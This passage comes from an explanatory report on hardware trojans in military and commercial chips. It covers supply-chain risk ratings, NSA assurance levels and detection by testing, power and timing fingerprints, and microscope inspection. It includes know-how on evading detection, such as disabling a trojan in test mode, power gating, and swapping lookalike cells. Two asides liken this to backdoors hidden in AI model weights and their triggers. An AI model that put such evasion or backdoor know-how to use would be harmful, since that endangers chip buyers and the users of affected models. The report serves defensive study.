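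It was equally critical of the name "quantifiable assurance", because it found that nobody can measure assurance. Reviewers can count the hours a batch of chips spent waiting, but to turn such numbers into a probability that a chip is clean, they would also need to know how often attackers tamper with chips and how often tampering leaves a trace. The pilot had no figures for the likelihood or impact of the threats it considered and treated them all as equally risky.

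The panel recommended that suppliers prepare assurance cases instead. An assurance case states a claim, the argument and evidence for it, and the assumptions the argument depends on. For the encryption chip, the claim might be that the foundry added nothing to the design. The evidence might include lot records and test results, and one assumption might be that nobody falsified the records. A critic can then attack a particular step or assumption, which is difficult when a supplier offers only a score or a certificate. The evidence-based assurance that the Department of Defense has allowed since 2025 relies on evaluating evidence in a similar way.

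The panel wanted foundries to offer protection in layers on top of their ordinary commercial process. One layer would provide the data checks, another would meet export rules, and a third would protect classified work. Each program would buy only the layers it needed. Cost estimates for the classified layer ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel said none of them was credible without further analysis.

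Which method is suitable also depends on the factory. An old plant with little automation already relies on its staff and produces few useful records, so data checks would add little there. Advanced plants do produce useful records, and extra controls on their staff would be expensive for what they achieved.

### Is the foundry really the main danger?

The panel also rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, given the safeguards then available. The table lists its ratings. "Varies" means the risk depends mainly on decisions by the military program.

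| Stage | Risk that someone alters the chip | Risk that secrets leak |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | varies | varies |
| Design | high | varies |
| Verification of the design | medium to high | varies |
| Mask making | medium to low | low |
| Wafer fabrication | medium to low | low |
| Packaging | high | medium to high |
| Testing after manufacture | high | medium to high |
| Configuration and programming | high | varies |
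| Integration into a system | varies | varies |
| Operation and maintenance | varies | varies |

Coleman notes that this contradicts common belief. The department had concentrated on protecting masks and wafers, and had done very little for the stages where the panel saw the most danger. It also had the least influence over wafer fabrication, which commercial companies control, and much more over design, which its own contractors usually do. The panel concluded that the department should not prioritize further protection for mask making and wafer fabrication.

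Academic researchers have made nearly the opposite choice, since much of their work assumes a clean design and an untrusted foundry.

The panel argued that advanced factories are highly automated, measure everything, and guard their customers' designs closely because their business depends on it. It therefore thought that altering a chip or a process there without detection would be extremely difficult, and that attackers would find almost everything else easier to attack. The panel was well placed to judge, since its members included the head of hardware reverse engineering at the NSA and a former chief technology officer of Intel, and it received classified briefings.

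But Coleman gives no incident counts or experiments to support the ratings, so outsiders can't check them. The panel also included staff from Intel and Microsoft, which had both taken part in RAMP and had an interest in the outcome. The ratings may still be right, but they are expert opinion.

The researchers have shown in detail how a foundry, or one employee with access to the layout file, could insert a trojan, but not how often this happens or how the risk compares with the risk of one being inserted during design. They probably also focus on foundries because this is practical to study. If they assume the design is clean, they have a golden reference and can measure how well a detection method works.

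Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups assume different attackers. The panel seems to have had in mind an intruder or a disloyal employee inside an honest company, and the company's monitoring would catch them. Many research papers treat the foundry itself as hostile, in which case its monitoring offers no protection.

Even in an honest foundry, some changes would be hard to find in production data. Factory checks are designed to detect wafers that differ from the rest. If someone swaps a few standard cells in the layout file before the mask maker receives it, every wafer has the same change, so none looks unusual. To find it, the buyer would have to compare the chip or the masks with the original design, for example by imaging the chip under a microscope.

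The panel limited its review to advanced digital chips, roughly those made with 12-nanometre or newer processes. Its ratings therefore may not apply to the older factories that make many of the military's custom chips.

Other recent work treats both design and manufacturing as dangerous. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, places the risk of trojans in the early stages of design and manufacturing. *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a study for Cyberagentur, the German government's cybersecurity research agency, has a chapter on untrusted design houses and foundries.

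The panel makes a good case for spending more on design, packaging and testing. Its case for spending less on checking the foundry's work is weaker, especially for a buyer who distrusts the company that owns the foundry.

### The NSA's three levels of assurance

No military program can afford every safeguard for every chip. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out three levels of assurance for custom chips, including FPGAs, and explains how a program should choose among them. JFAC's laboratories publish a list of approved safeguards for each level.

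The choice begins with the whole system, such as an aircraft or a radio network, and the harm that would follow if it failed or an enemy subverted it.

- **Level 1** applies when failure would meaningfully reduce what the government can do, but the military would keep its essential capabilities.
- **Level 2** applies when the consequences would be grave and essential capabilities might suffer, but the military has backups and the failure would not spread across many other systems.
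- **Level 3** applies when failure could threaten the existence of the US government, spread across many military systems and interrupt essential capabilities.

The guidance does not cover systems below Level 1. The official who approves the program's major stages makes the final decision on the system's level. The program then assigns that level to every critical component and considers whether any component can have a lower one.

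In the NSA's example, a program is building an aircraft that needs Level 3. A component stays at Level 3 if its failure would end the mission or make it unacceptably worse. It can drop to Level 2 if its failure would cause only a partial and acceptable loss, and to Level 1 if the effect would be negligible.

Even a simple component that handles no secrets can be important. An enemy who controlled the chip that manages electrical power, for example, could shut down everything else. Components also tend to trust one another, so the NSA says that no networked component should have a lower level of assurance than another with which it has a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. If the radio's display chip can send commands to its encryption chip, the two need the same level.

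A user of AI models could make a similar assessment without the publisher's help. A model that suggests film titles needs less protection than one that writes code for a power station, even if both use the same weights. The assessment would help the user decide how much to spend on looking for a backdoor in the weights and on limiting the damage it could do, though it would not show whether a backdoor exists.

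### Five factors for rating a threat

Each level covers a set of threats, which the NSA rates by how much an attack would require of the attacker and how useful it would be. The requirements are access, technology, and an investment of people, money and time. Usefulness depends on the value of the effect and on targetability, meaning how well the attacker can control which system the attack hits and when.

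| Factor | Level 1 | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | one available way in, such as an internet-connected network | one difficult way in, such as an isolated network, or several available ones | several difficult ways in |
| Technology | tools and methods that are already public | methods that research has shown to be practical but that are not yet publicly available | methods that a known adversary could feasibly develop |
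| Investment | up to about 6 person-years | up to 50 person-years | a national effort directed by a state |
| Value of effect | disables or subverts the system | creates a weakness for later use | makes the system perform worse |
| Targetability | the attacker controls the target and timing | only some systems are affected, and the attacker cannot choose which | the attacker can hardly aim the attack or predict its result |

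Level 1 covers cheap attacks that give the attacker a lot of control, because these are the most likely. Higher levels add attacks that cost more or achieve less. A trojan that disables a radio when a certain message arrives gives the attacker that control, so it belongs at Level 1 if it is also cheap to insert. If a foundry thins a wire so that radios wear out early, nobody can control when they fail. The NSA leaves this kind of untriggered damage out of Level 1 and requires it to be considered only for the most critical systems.

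The access factor shows how far the NSA relies on clearances. At Level 1, a program must assume that any single American without a clearance might be working for the enemy. At Level 2, it must assume the same of any single person with a clearance, so it can't rely on one engineer, however carefully the government has investigated that person.

The NSA explains in a footnote that the government has no specific way to assess whether a person is likely to take part in sabotage. It considers redundancy an equally valid safeguard, so a program could have two people check the same work instead of relying on one person's clearance. This supports the panel's view that accreditation does more to protect secrets than to prevent tampering.

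The ratings are also relevant to the dispute about foundries. The NSA counts a foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain as a single available point of access, the easiest kind. It also counts published academic research as existing public technology. By these criteria, a cell swap at a foreign-owned foundry could be a Level 1 threat if it took little effort and gave the attacker control. The panel thought such an attack would probably be detected, but the chance of detection is not one of the NSA's five factors. It enters only indirectly, as one of the drawbacks of gaining access and of a poorly aimed attack.

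The figures of 6 and 50 person-years describe the attacker's effort, not the chip's safety. A chip reaches Level 1 when the program has applied approved safeguards against every relevant Level 1 threat, but the level is not an estimate of how likely the chip is to be clean.

### Guidance for ASICs arrives in 2026

The NSA wrote its first detailed guides for FPGAs, and by June 2023 it had published one for each level of assurance. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the Level 2 guide, lists ten threats. For example, an attacker might swap the file that configures the chip, alter the vendor's design software while the vendor is developing it, or insert a trojan into a whole family of FPGAs during its design, so that even genuine parts would contain it.

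The NSA first published guidance for ASICs on 25 August 2026, four years after it defined the levels. It released a threat catalog and a guide to Level 1, and it plans guides to the other two levels. The catalog sorts the ways an enemy could compromise an ASIC into 18 categories, including design requirements, computer systems, design software and blocks from outside vendors (Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*).

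According to a fuller account by Rambus, a company that sells chips and security designs, the Level 1 guide covers threats from the first requirements through wafer manufacture, testing and packaging to the instructions supplied with the chip. This range includes both the foundry and the stages that worried the panel most. Programs study their own circumstances, then choose among several safeguards for each threat.

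The guide keeps the rule that programs must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. If any step takes place outside the accredited system, programs should add checks to find and reduce its risks. For example, a program that uses an accredited foundry but buys a processor block from an ordinary vendor would need to check the block. *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, a summary by the cryptography company PQShield, adds that programs should treat any encryption blocks they buy as untrusted and verify them independently.

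The guide mainly covers packages that contain a single die. It excludes most designs that combine several dies in one package, although advanced chips increasingly use them. It also excludes software that runs on the chip.

Off-the-shelf parts have received even less attention. In 2022 the NSA listed three guides for these parts, one for each level of assurance, as available or expected. None appears in its list of publications, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, which includes the August 2026 reports. Coleman's panel had already criticised the department for leaving off-the-shelf parts out of its work on quantifiable assurance.

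They are difficult to include because the method depends on records that only the maker has. A military program can demand design files and factory data in its contract for a custom chip, though the GPS program still did not receive everything. Someone who buys a finished chip from a catalogue usually has no right to these records, and neither does someone who downloads a model's weights.

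## Looking for trojans by testing and measuring a working chip

A buyer who can't get the maker's records, or doesn't believe them, can still test the chip by feeding in inputs and checking the outputs, or by measuring how much power it draws and how quickly it responds. Neither method damages the chip, so the buyer can in principle use both on every chip it receives. The Defense Science Board doubted in 2005 that electrical tests could reliably reveal a changed chip, and researchers have since tried to find out how much such tests can detect.

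### Why factory tests miss trojans

Factory testers look for manufacturing defects. Their software uses the netlist of the intended design to work through a list of possible faults, such as a wire stuck at 0. For each fault, it finds an input that would make a faulty chip give a different output from a sound one. The tests may cover every fault on the list, but the list includes only faults in the cells and wires of the intended design. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar (2010) point out in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* that even 100 per cent coverage of manufacturing faults guarantees nothing about trojans.

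Many factory tests also use a scan mode, which links the chip's storage elements into a chain so testers can load and read their values directly. An attacker can wire a trojan to stay off in test mode, according to *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), lecture slides from the University of New Mexico.

Testers who apply random inputs instead are unlikely to hit a long trigger. A 64-bit trigger, as in the earlier example, fires about once in 18 billion billion random inputs. A tester who applies a billion inputs a second for a year tries about 32 million billion of them, which gives a 0.17 per cent chance of hitting the trigger. Each bit that the attacker adds to the trigger halves that chance.

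The attacker can get the same protection with fewer wires by using signals inside the chip that almost never take one of their two values. Random inputs set each input bit to 0 or 1 equally often. If each internal signal takes the needed value only once in 1,000 tests, and the signals vary independently, seven of them make a rarer trigger than 64 input bits. The attacker can also add a counter so that the trojan acts only after a rare event has happened many times, as described in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008).

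A test that triggers the trojan may still fail to detect it. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra note in *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis* that the trojan's effect must also reach an output the tester can see. A payload that broadcasts the key by radio might never change an output.

Random testing is no more promising for finding a backdoor in a model. A trigger of four specific words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, is one of about 6 billion billion possible sequences.

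### Tests aimed at rarely used signals

Testers can improve their odds of finding a trojan by guessing which signals an attacker would use to trigger it. A trigger that rarely fires probably depends on signals that rarely take a certain value, and testers can identify those signals by simulating the clean design.

Testing every combination of them is impractical. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009), in *MERO*, calculated that a circuit of only 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals. Counting the places where the payload could act, it has about 100 billion possible trojans. Their method, also called MERO, instead makes each rare signal take its rare value many times, in the hope that several do so together. It has four steps:

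1. Simulate the clean netlist with 100,000 random inputs, and list the signals that take one of their values no more than 20 per cent of the time.
2. Rank the random inputs by how many rare values each one produces.
3. Starting with the best, flip one bit of the input at a time and keep any change that produces more rare values.
4. Continue until every listed signal has taken its rare value at least 1,000 times.

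Chakraborty and colleagues also worked out how often a trigger should fire during these tests. If the trigger needs *q* independent signals, and the first takes its rare value *N* times, the expected number of firings is roughly

*N* × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*<sub>q</sub>

where each *p* is the probability that one of the other signals takes its rare value. With *N* at 1,000 and every *p* at 0.2, a four-signal trigger fires about eight times. An eight-signal trigger is expected to fire only 0.013 times, so the tests would almost certainly miss it.

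The researchers tried the method on eight simulated circuits. The table gives the average share of trojans that each set of tests detected.

| Tests | Two-signal triggers | Four-signal triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for manufacturing faults | 58% | 13% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 88% | 72% |
| MERO, about 14,500 inputs | 94% | 83% |

MERO's main advantage over random inputs was a much shorter test. On three of the circuits, the longer random set caught more of the four-signal trojans. The largest circuit had only 6,500 signals, and preparing and checking the tests took an average of more than 13 hours per circuit on a workstation of the time.

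The choice of trojans also favored MERO, because Chakraborty and colleagues picked the trigger signals at random from the same list of rare signals that MERO targets. The results therefore apply to an attacker who uses two or four of those signals, and the formula suggests that adding a few more would defeat the tests. MERO also needs a clean netlist, so it suits a buyer who made the design and distrusts the foundry.

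Checking a chip's outputs has the advantage that each output is either right or wrong, so small manufacturing differences between chips don't affect the result. Once a trojan is triggered, one made of a few gates is as easy to detect as a large one. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommended using MERO alongside power measurements, which they thought worked better for trojans larger than about 0.1 per cent of the chip's area.

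### Fingerprinting a chip

A dormant trojan still has to monitor signals for its trigger. Its cells leak a little current all the time and draw more when those signals change. This creates a side channel, a physical trace of the chip's activity such as its power use, timing or electromagnetic emission. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed using side channels to find trojans without triggering them.

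1. The buyer takes a few chips, runs the same inputs through each, and records the power they draw. It repeats the measurements and averages them to remove noise from the instruments.
2. From these records it builds a fingerprint, a statistical description of the normal power use and of how much it varies from chip to chip.
3. It takes the measured chips apart layer by layer and compares them with the design, to confirm that they were clean. The measurements have to come first because the chips don't survive.
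4. It runs the same inputs through the remaining chips and flags any whose power use doesn't fit the fingerprint.

A trojan is hard to distinguish from normal variation between chips. Two chips from the same wafer always differ slightly, for example in the thickness of a layer or the width of a wire. Engineers call these differences process variation, and they often change the power use by more than a small trojan does. Averaging measurements can't remove them because they are part of the chip.

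Agrawal and colleagues used a statistical technique that breaks the power signal into separate patterns. A trojan's small contribution is easier to see in the patterns where clean chips barely differ from one another.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on simulated encryption circuits, with process variation set at ±2, ±5 and ±7.5 per cent. The trojans were counters and comparators, and the smallest took up about 0.01 per cent of the circuit. The researchers reported that they could detect trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit, and called the results preliminary.

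On a modern chip with a billion transistors, 0.01 per cent is 100,000 transistors, while a trojan of a few dozen cells might need only 200. The researchers expected that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design the chips differently. Jin and Makris judged that the method worked when the trojan was relatively large and process variation relatively low.

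Jin and Makris measured timing instead. An extra cell on a signal's path delays the signal by the same amount however large the rest of the chip is. They simulated 990 clean copies of an encryption circuit and 800 copies with trojans, varying the delays by up to 7.5 per cent in either direction, and recorded 10,432 path delays for each copy. For each of the circuit's 64 outputs, they reduced the delays to three numbers and drew a boundary around the clean copies. They treated a copy as suspect if it fell well outside any of the 64 boundaries.

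This caught every copy with a trojan that altered a signal, although these trojans took up only 0.13 per cent of the circuit. The fourth trojan, a counter, was about six times larger but harder to detect. It only read a signal, so it added a slight electrical load to the path but no extra cell.

The University of New Mexico slides describe an experiment by Aarestad and colleagues, who measured 45 real chips from IBM's 65-nanometre process. They recorded the current at four points on each chip, so that a local disturbance would show up more clearly than in the total current. They also corrected for electrical differences between chips, which helped them detect more of the emulated trojans. But the emulated trojans were transistors that the researchers could switch off to get a clean reading from the same chip, which a buyer can't do with a real trojan.

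An attacker who knows about fingerprinting can design a trojan to evade it. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan built a trojan with power gating, a common technique for cutting off power to idle circuits, and showed that the trojan could escape advanced side-channel fingerprinting while dormant.

Fingerprinting also depends heavily on the third step, in which the buyer inspects the sample chips under a microscope. If the inspection misses a trojan, the trojan's power use becomes part of the fingerprint, and every other chip with the same trojan looks normal. A trojan added in the layout file or the masks is in every chip, so an inspection that finds it in the samples has already exposed it. The power measurements are most useful when an attacker has altered only some of the chips, for example by swapping a tray during shipping, because the buyer then needs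 a way to check the chips it hasn't destroyed.

### What DARPA's TRUST program set out to do

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its TRUST in Integrated Circuits program after the Defense Science Board's warning. Collins (2007), in *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort*, assumed an adversary with the resources of a state and a modern chip industry. Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) reported the first contracts.

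DARPA's TRUST program covered changes to an ASIC during design, changes by an untrusted foundry, and changes to FPGAs or their configuration. According to *TRUST*, DARPA's web page about the program, the aim was to detect any change to a chip, whether or not it did harm. The program therefore didn't have to define a trojan in advance.

*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the targets for the first of three one-year phases. Teams had 480 hours of combined human and machine time to examine a chip with 100,000 transistors. They had to find 90 per cent of the transistors that an untrusted foundry had changed, while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1 per cent of the others. The detection target was also 90 per cent for FPGA designs, but 80 per cent for ASIC designs. Each later phase required teams to examine more transistors in less time and with fewer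 errors.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is high for a large chip. It allows about 100 wrongly flagged transistors on a test chip with about 100,000 transistors, but a million on a chip with a billion.

Detection and false-alarm rates also depend on how transistors are counted. Collins describes a chip with a million transistors, two of which are malicious. One test finds one of the two and wrongly flags four others, so it detects 50 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 0.0004 per cent. Another test shows only that an adding circuit of 2,048 transistors misbehaves. It detects 100 per cent, because both malicious transistors are in the adder, but its false-alarm rate is about 0.2 per cent, and someone still has to search the adder to find them.

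These measures favoured microscope inspection over fingerprinting. Fingerprinting usually gives one result for the whole chip, and Wilt and colleagues calculated that such a method would need many test chips to show that it met the false-alarm target. A method could show this on a single chip of 100,000 transistors only if it raised no false alarms and could narrow a change down to fewer than 43 transistors.

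Collins (2008), in *Trust in Integrated Circuits*, called the goals extremely challenging even with the new tools. The papers from 2007 and 2008 set out targets, and DARPA's web page gives no detection rates, so none of these sources shows whether any team succeeded. According to USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, one participant built on TRUST's results to make about ten test designs for a later DARPA program, IRIS.

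### Doing without a golden chip

Fingerprinting requires chips proved free of trojans, but in 2009 Chakraborty and colleagues wrote that taking apart and checking a single chip could take months. Researchers have therefore looked for other references to compare chips against.

A buyer can compare a chip with itself. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes this approach, called self-referencing, as a way to reduce the effect of process variation. If the radio chip contains two identical processing blocks, for example, they should draw similar currents for the same inputs. Manufacturing differences that affect the whole chip mostly cancel out when the buyer compares the blocks, but a trojan present in both cancels out too. To compare parts that aren't identical, the buyer has to know how they should differ, which usually requires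 a clean design.

Another substitute is a simulation. *LASCA* (2020) describes an earlier method that predicts a clean chip's power use from a trusted simulation and readings from process monitors, small circuits spread over the chip that show how its manufacture turned out. This requires a clean design, untampered monitors, and accurate models of the foundry's transistors. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar count such models among the untrusted inputs to chip design. A hostile foundry might supply models that overstate normal power use, which could hide the extra power a trojan uses.

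Ismari and colleagues, whose method the University of New Mexico slides also describe, average the delay of each path over many chips. Random manufacturing differences cancel out, but a trojan in every chip adds a delay each time, so its effect remains. The buyer then compares the average with a single simulation of the clean design. This method works best when the trojan is in every chip, which is the case where fingerprinting adds least. A trojan in only a few chips would almost disappear in the average.

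*LASCA* presents a method that assumes neither a golden chip nor a golden model. Testers measure a path's delay by raising the clock speed in steps until the path gives a wrong result, then train a machine-learning model on these measurements. The model can learn what is normal only if most of the paths in its training data are clean.

These methods do not need a clean chip, but most still need a clean design, which a buyer who uses vendors' blocks may not have.

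### High scores on small circuits

Researchers have developed software that searches the netlists of bought-in blocks for trojans before the chip is made. Many recent detectors treat the netlist as a graph, a network of points joined by lines, and learn from labelled examples how trojans tend to be connected. They work without a clean copy of the suspect design but require examples of trojans in other designs.

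The usual source of test circuits is TrustHub, a public collection of clean circuits and versions with trojans added. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) observe that detectors that do very well on such academic circuits often do badly on industrial designs. The largest TrustHub circuits have tens of thousands of gates, while a production netlist commonly has tens to hundreds of millions of cells.

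A detector that scores well on a small circuit can give mostly false alarms on a large one, even if its error rates stay the same. A detector might find 90 per cent of the wires in a trojan and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the clean ones. In a circuit of 1,000 wires, 50 of them in the trojan, it would flag 45 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so most of its warnings would be right. In a design with a million wires, 500 of them in the trojan, it would flag 450 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so only about one warning in 23 would be right.

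In November 2025, Popryho and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on TrustHub would work on larger designs. They used seven designs, the largest with 1.8 million points and 9.7 million connections. A program found signals that were hard to control or observe, then inserted triggers and payloads based on templates that a language model had drafted. Another program learned to choose places where detectors would have difficulty. The payloads were harmless stand-ins, and the researchers checked that each design still worked.

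Three detectors were tried on seven designs. HW2VEC could not process the four largest, and from the second design onwards it did no better than chance on the rarest 1 per cent of signals. Netwise processed all seven but was less sensitive on the four largest. NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49 to 70 per cent. Netwise and NetVGE both found parts of the affected regions but not the exact trigger.

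A warning about the right region could still help an engineer, so Popryho and colleagues are a little too harsh on NetVGE when they summarise this as a failure to detect the trojans. NetVGE's accuracy is also hard to interpret, because trojans typically make up less than 0.1 per cent of a design. A detector that called every wire clean would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Still, the result is a strong reason to be cautious about scores on small circuits. The research group had developed two of the three detectors, so it had little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. The designs were far larger than the usual benchmarks but smaller than many production chips.

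If a detector misses a known trojan that researchers wrote, even under favourable conditions, a buyer has no reason to rely on it against an unknown one. Success is harder to interpret, because the detection rate depends on which trojans the researchers chose. MERO's test trojans used the signals that MERO targets, while Popryho's group looked for places where a trojan would be hard to detect. Neither sample shows how often a detector would catch a real attacker's trojan, since the attacker can study the published method and try many designs against it before choosing one.

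Independent testing can at least stop researchers from choosing trojans that suit their own methods. In TRUST, one government team made the test chips, another was responsible for the metrics, and a red team from MIT Lincoln Laboratory also took part. But even a red team has to guess what a hostile state would build. Wilt and colleagues add that an adversary may leave some designs alone to avoid exposure, so a foundry's clean record on earlier chips does not prove that the next one is free of trojans.

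## Comparing a finished chip with its design under the microscope

A buyer that has its own layout file can take a finished chip apart and check whether the foundry built what the file describes. The inspector doesn't have to trigger a trojan or detect its power use, because an added or altered part is visible even when dormant. But the inspection destroys the chip and can reveal only changes that look different from the original.

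The Defense Science Board doubted this method too in 2005. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, have since tried it on whole chips and published their images, so other groups can check the results.

### The Bochum experiment

Puschner and colleagues examined four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Team member Thorben Moos had designed them during his doctoral research, so the researchers had both the chips and their layout files.

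The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's 2023 press release *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. This works because comparing a chip with its design reveals a mismatch whichever of the two has changed. The inspectors didn't know what he had changed or where.

Moos made ten changes to each file. Puschner, Moos and colleagues describe them in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022), the record of the published data. Four of the ten replaced a working cell in the file with a filler cell, which has no logic function and occupies a gap between working cells. The chip then had a working cell where the file showed a filler, as if the foundry had added the working cell. The other six replaced a working cell in the file with a different one of the same size, as if the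 foundry had swapped one for the other.

The inspection had five steps:

1. Mill and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip until the lowest layer, which contains the cells, is visible.
2. Photograph this layer with a scanning electron microscope and stitch the pictures together. The 65-nanometre chip took 4,225 pictures.
3. Line up the result with the layout file and cut out a picture of every cell.
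4. Where the file shows a filler, look for vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots and indicate a working cell.
5. Everywhere else, compare each cell with another that has the same name in the file, and flag it if the two look different.

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
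| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

Of the 517 false alarms, 360 came from the 28-nanometre chip, which also had all three missed swaps. A reader of the press release could think the chips made on the three larger processes produced them, because it mentions about 500 false alarms right after describing the perfect detection on those chips. The release also puts the number of cells examined at more than 1.5 million, while the team's table adds up to 3.4 million. The lower figure may leave out filler cells.

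With either total, the false-alarm rate is low, at 0.015 per cent of all the cells in the table. One person could look through 517 pictures in about a day. A cleaner laboratory could avoid most of the 161 false alarms caused by dust and other debris.

The detection rate at 28 nanometres is much less certain because it rests on only six swaps. Three misses out of six are statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. Moos also placed his changes at random, while a real attacker would choose swaps that are hard to see.

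The chips were also small. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre, and imaging it took about 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about five months to image a chip of 100 square millimetres. If that chip had 200 million cells and the same false-alarm rate, someone would have to check about 49,000 flagged cells. More microscopes and better software would help, so the time and labour are more an obstacle for a buyer with a small budget than a fundamental limit.

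The images also covered only the lowest layer, so this inspection would have missed changes made only to the wiring above the cells. To check the wiring, an inspector has to remove and photograph the layers one at a time. EDFA (2025), a magazine for engineers who investigate failed chips, calls doing this across a whole chip a significant challenge, especially for processes of 10 nanometres and below.

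### Cells that look alike

The three swaps may have been missed because the pictures of the smallest chip were too poor, which a better microscope would fix, or because some cells in the 28-nanometre library really do look alike. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the published images in 2026 to find out which. Three of the six researchers had worked on the original experiment.

The researchers reduced each type of cell to the pattern of its vias. For each type, they took 50 pictures, lined them up, and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. This removed nearly all the noise, since dust rarely falls on the same spot twice. They then compared every pair of types with the same width but different functions and calculated the share of vias that matched, so identical patterns score 1. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 coincide, the score is 0.75.

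Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. But five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 1. Four consisted of an inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth consisted of an XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each had one pair that scored 1. The 65-nanometre library had none, although its closest pairs scored 0.97.

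A foundry could therefore reverse a cell's function without any change visible in these images. Sharper images of the same layer wouldn't distinguish the identical pairs, because their vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect that removing layers from the front to expose the lowest wiring would reveal little or nothing more for such pairs. They also predict that newer processes will have more lookalikes, because cells become more regular as they shrink. This is plausible, but they had only one library at each size, so some of the difference between sizes could be due to the particular libraries.

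The team laid out two complete chips around Ibex, a small processor core, to find out how much damage such swaps could do. Processors reserve some memory and settings for the operating system, and a circuit checks whether a program has permission to use them. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre design, or three in the 65-nanometre one, made this circuit approve every request. Any program could then have read encryption keys stored in protected memory. The researchers confirmed this in simulation but didn't manufacture the chips.

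This trojan had no trigger, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would notice it at once. The researchers say that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps. The example shows that a few invisible changes can be very harmful, but it doesn't show that such a small trojan would also get past ordinary testing.

### A better detector, and a way to avoid lookalikes

Dorschel and colleagues also built a new detector. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it didn't look like its reference picture, so dust or a blurred image could cause a false alarm. The new software flags a cell only if its vias fit another cell type clearly better than the type named in the layout file. A stray bright spot makes the cell a worse match for every type, so it seldom changes which type fits best.

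The new detector found all 24 of the swapped cells from 2023, including the three that the first team had missed. It reduced false alarms about swapped cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip. False alarms rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip, although the paper's introduction lists that chip among the improvements. On the 65-nanometre chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. The researchers recommend using the old and new methods together.

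Better software found the three missed swaps in the old images, which is encouraging. But the team developed it on those same images and 24 swaps, so new chips would be a fairer test.

The researchers also ran a larger test on lookalike cells. They took every picture of one cell type in a pair, labelled it as the other type, and checked whether the software flagged the mismatch. It usually missed the mismatch for the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres, but did much better from the sixth pair onwards. The chip had 5,379 XOR cells of the type in the identical XOR pair, so an attacker would have had many cells to choose from.

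The remedy is to leave lookalike cells out of the design. The team told its design software not to use the nine cell types in the five pairs, and the software built the same processor from other cells. The chip's area grew by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent, and timing got worse by 0.047 per cent. The foundry still has the banned cells in its library and could put them into the chip, but they would look visibly different from any cell they replaced.

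This precaution takes little work for a buyer that makes its own design, but it doesn't help with chips that already exist. Someone has to analyse each library only once. For the 28-nanometre library, that took a few hours of human work and about a day of computing on a laptop.

### Changes to the silicon itself

All of this assumes an attacker who only swaps cells from the library. Dorschel and colleagues set that limit because they see no practical defence against an unrestricted attacker, though they don't prove this. The same microscope would still catch a clumsy addition by a hostile foundry, but a buyer can't be sure that it would catch every possible change.

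One such change involves dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) proposed a trojan made by changing only the dopants in some existing transistors. This can leave a transistor permanently on or off without changing its shape or wiring.

The researchers applied the idea to the random number generator design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, according to Threatpost's news report *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (Paar, 2022), lecture slides by one of the team, explains that the trojan cut the number of possible encryption keys from 2<sup>128</sup> to 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4 billion. An attacker could try all 4 billion in seconds, whereas nobody could try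 the full 2<sup>128</sup> in the lifetime of the universe. The trojan added no logic, and the team said that it would resist detailed optical inspection and comparison with a golden chip.

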